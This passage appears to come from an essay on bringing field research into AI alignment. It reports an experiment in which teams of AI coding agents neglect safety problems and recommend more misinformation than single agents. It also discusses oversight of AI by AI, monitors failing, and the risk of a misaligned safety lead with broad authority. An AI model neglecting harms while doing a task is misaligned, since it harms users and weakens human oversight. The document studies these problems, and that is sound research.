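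Several plausible remedies were unreliable. Teams did not consistently improve when agents reviewed one another's work, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety also did not help enough, as we would expect if sharing responsibility among eight agents leaves none of them responsible.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have looked harder for neglect in the runs that ended badly, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. Researchers could check for this bias by repeating the analysis with the outcomes hidden. A simpler explanation is that an agent told to write one part of a program may ignore the rest because it is following instructions, whether or not it thinks another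 agent will step in. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same narrow instructions and varying only whether it believes other agents are working on the program.

A second task gave weaker support. Agents built a program to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. They had to keep misinformation to 5% and attract five million views. Neither goal was attainable even separately, since only 45 articles were genuine and the 50 most viewed totaled about 4.3 million views. Single agents and teams faced the same difficulty, however, and teams again recommended more misinformation than single agents. The gap was 12 to 17 points for four of the models and only 3 for Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on the sepsis task. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Combining a lead with a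 document was still the most reliable remedy.

There was a clear gap with Opus 4.1 on ten consulting tasks, some of them ethically dubious, and an independent ethics lead more than closed it. The gap was smaller with most of the other models. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, will hold elsewhere.

### From the experiment back to the field

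Social scientists observed that groups of people let serious problems pass, and proposed a mechanism. Decades later, Srinivasan and colleagues turned that mechanism into three countable behaviours and tested ways to change them. They did no fieldwork and needed no joint institution, since a well-known idea from published research was enough. Recent field findings may reach alignment research less easily because few yet have such a short name or clear mechanism.

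The remaining step is to return to organisations that use teams of agents. Field researchers could review the records of real projects there and note whether anyone, human or AI, tested the finished product, noticed a harm and tried to fix it. They could then compare projects with and without a named safety lead.

Field observation might also reveal effects that the experiment could not. The experiment's teams included only AI agents, but in a company an agent with two incompatible goals could ask a person which one matters more. Appointing a safety lead to remedy the diffusion of responsibility among agents might also shift the problem to their supervisors, who could become less careful because they assume that the lead has checked everything.

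Researchers could study other organisational practices in the same way. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, and attribute its success to technical safeguards combined with a culture of measuring and managing risk. Field researchers could find out which of its habits make engineers act on a warning, and alignment researchers could try those habits on agents.

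### Human oversight in a shared research agenda

A finding can also spread through research agendas, which funders and laboratories use to choose topics. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers, contributed to one such agenda, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including human oversight, which approval fatigue would fall under.

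The Consensus's priorities for loss of control include tests that work even when a model detects them, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand the result. Field researchers might therefore need to study not only whether staff read an agent's requests, but also whether they notice when an automated monitor fails.

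Bengio and colleagues also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Researchers need interviews and observation, rather than another test of a model, to learn why organisations don't use methods they already have. For mental health, the Consensus recommends real-world trials with a gradual release, as in medicine. Companies could study human oversight in the same way.

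Another of the ten principles is least privilege, giving an agent no more access than its task requires. This could conflict with the remedy that Srinivasan and colleagues found most useful, a safety lead that could change any file. All their agents were cooperative, but a misaligned lead with such broad authority would have more opportunity to do harm. An experiment could test whether a lead that can stop a release, but cannot rewrite other agents' work, protects just as well.

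### Outside researchers inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for the outside evaluators they had agreed to embed. Anthropic's October post, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), reported that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

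OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area of work. The four organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could let a field researcher see, for instance, what happens to a warning that arrives just before a release. But the agreements are for assessing safety, so organisational research would have to fit within that scope. The assessors are mainly technical organisations and might need to bring in an ethnographer, though METR has also studied how developers work.

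Redactions could damage a field study more than a technical one. A test result may still make sense without the model's name, but readers may not be able to understand why a team ignored a warning if the product, the deadline and the manager's role are removed. Delays could also leave a description of how staff oversee agents out of date by the time it is published.

Staff would also need to know who will read the notes. Interviewers usually promise confidentiality, but an assessor looking for safety failures may have to report what they see. Staff who see the fieldworker as an inspector may be more careful during visits or keep their doubts to themselves.

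Researchers who spend a long time at a company, sharing offices and friends with the people they study, may begin to share their assumptions and may hesitate to publish something that could end their access. This risk to their independence is a strong objection to relying on embedded research alone. As a partial safeguard, a second researcher with no ties to the company could analyse the anonymised notes separately. The company and the researchers could also agree in writing, before the first interview, on exactly what the company may remove and how long it may delay publication.
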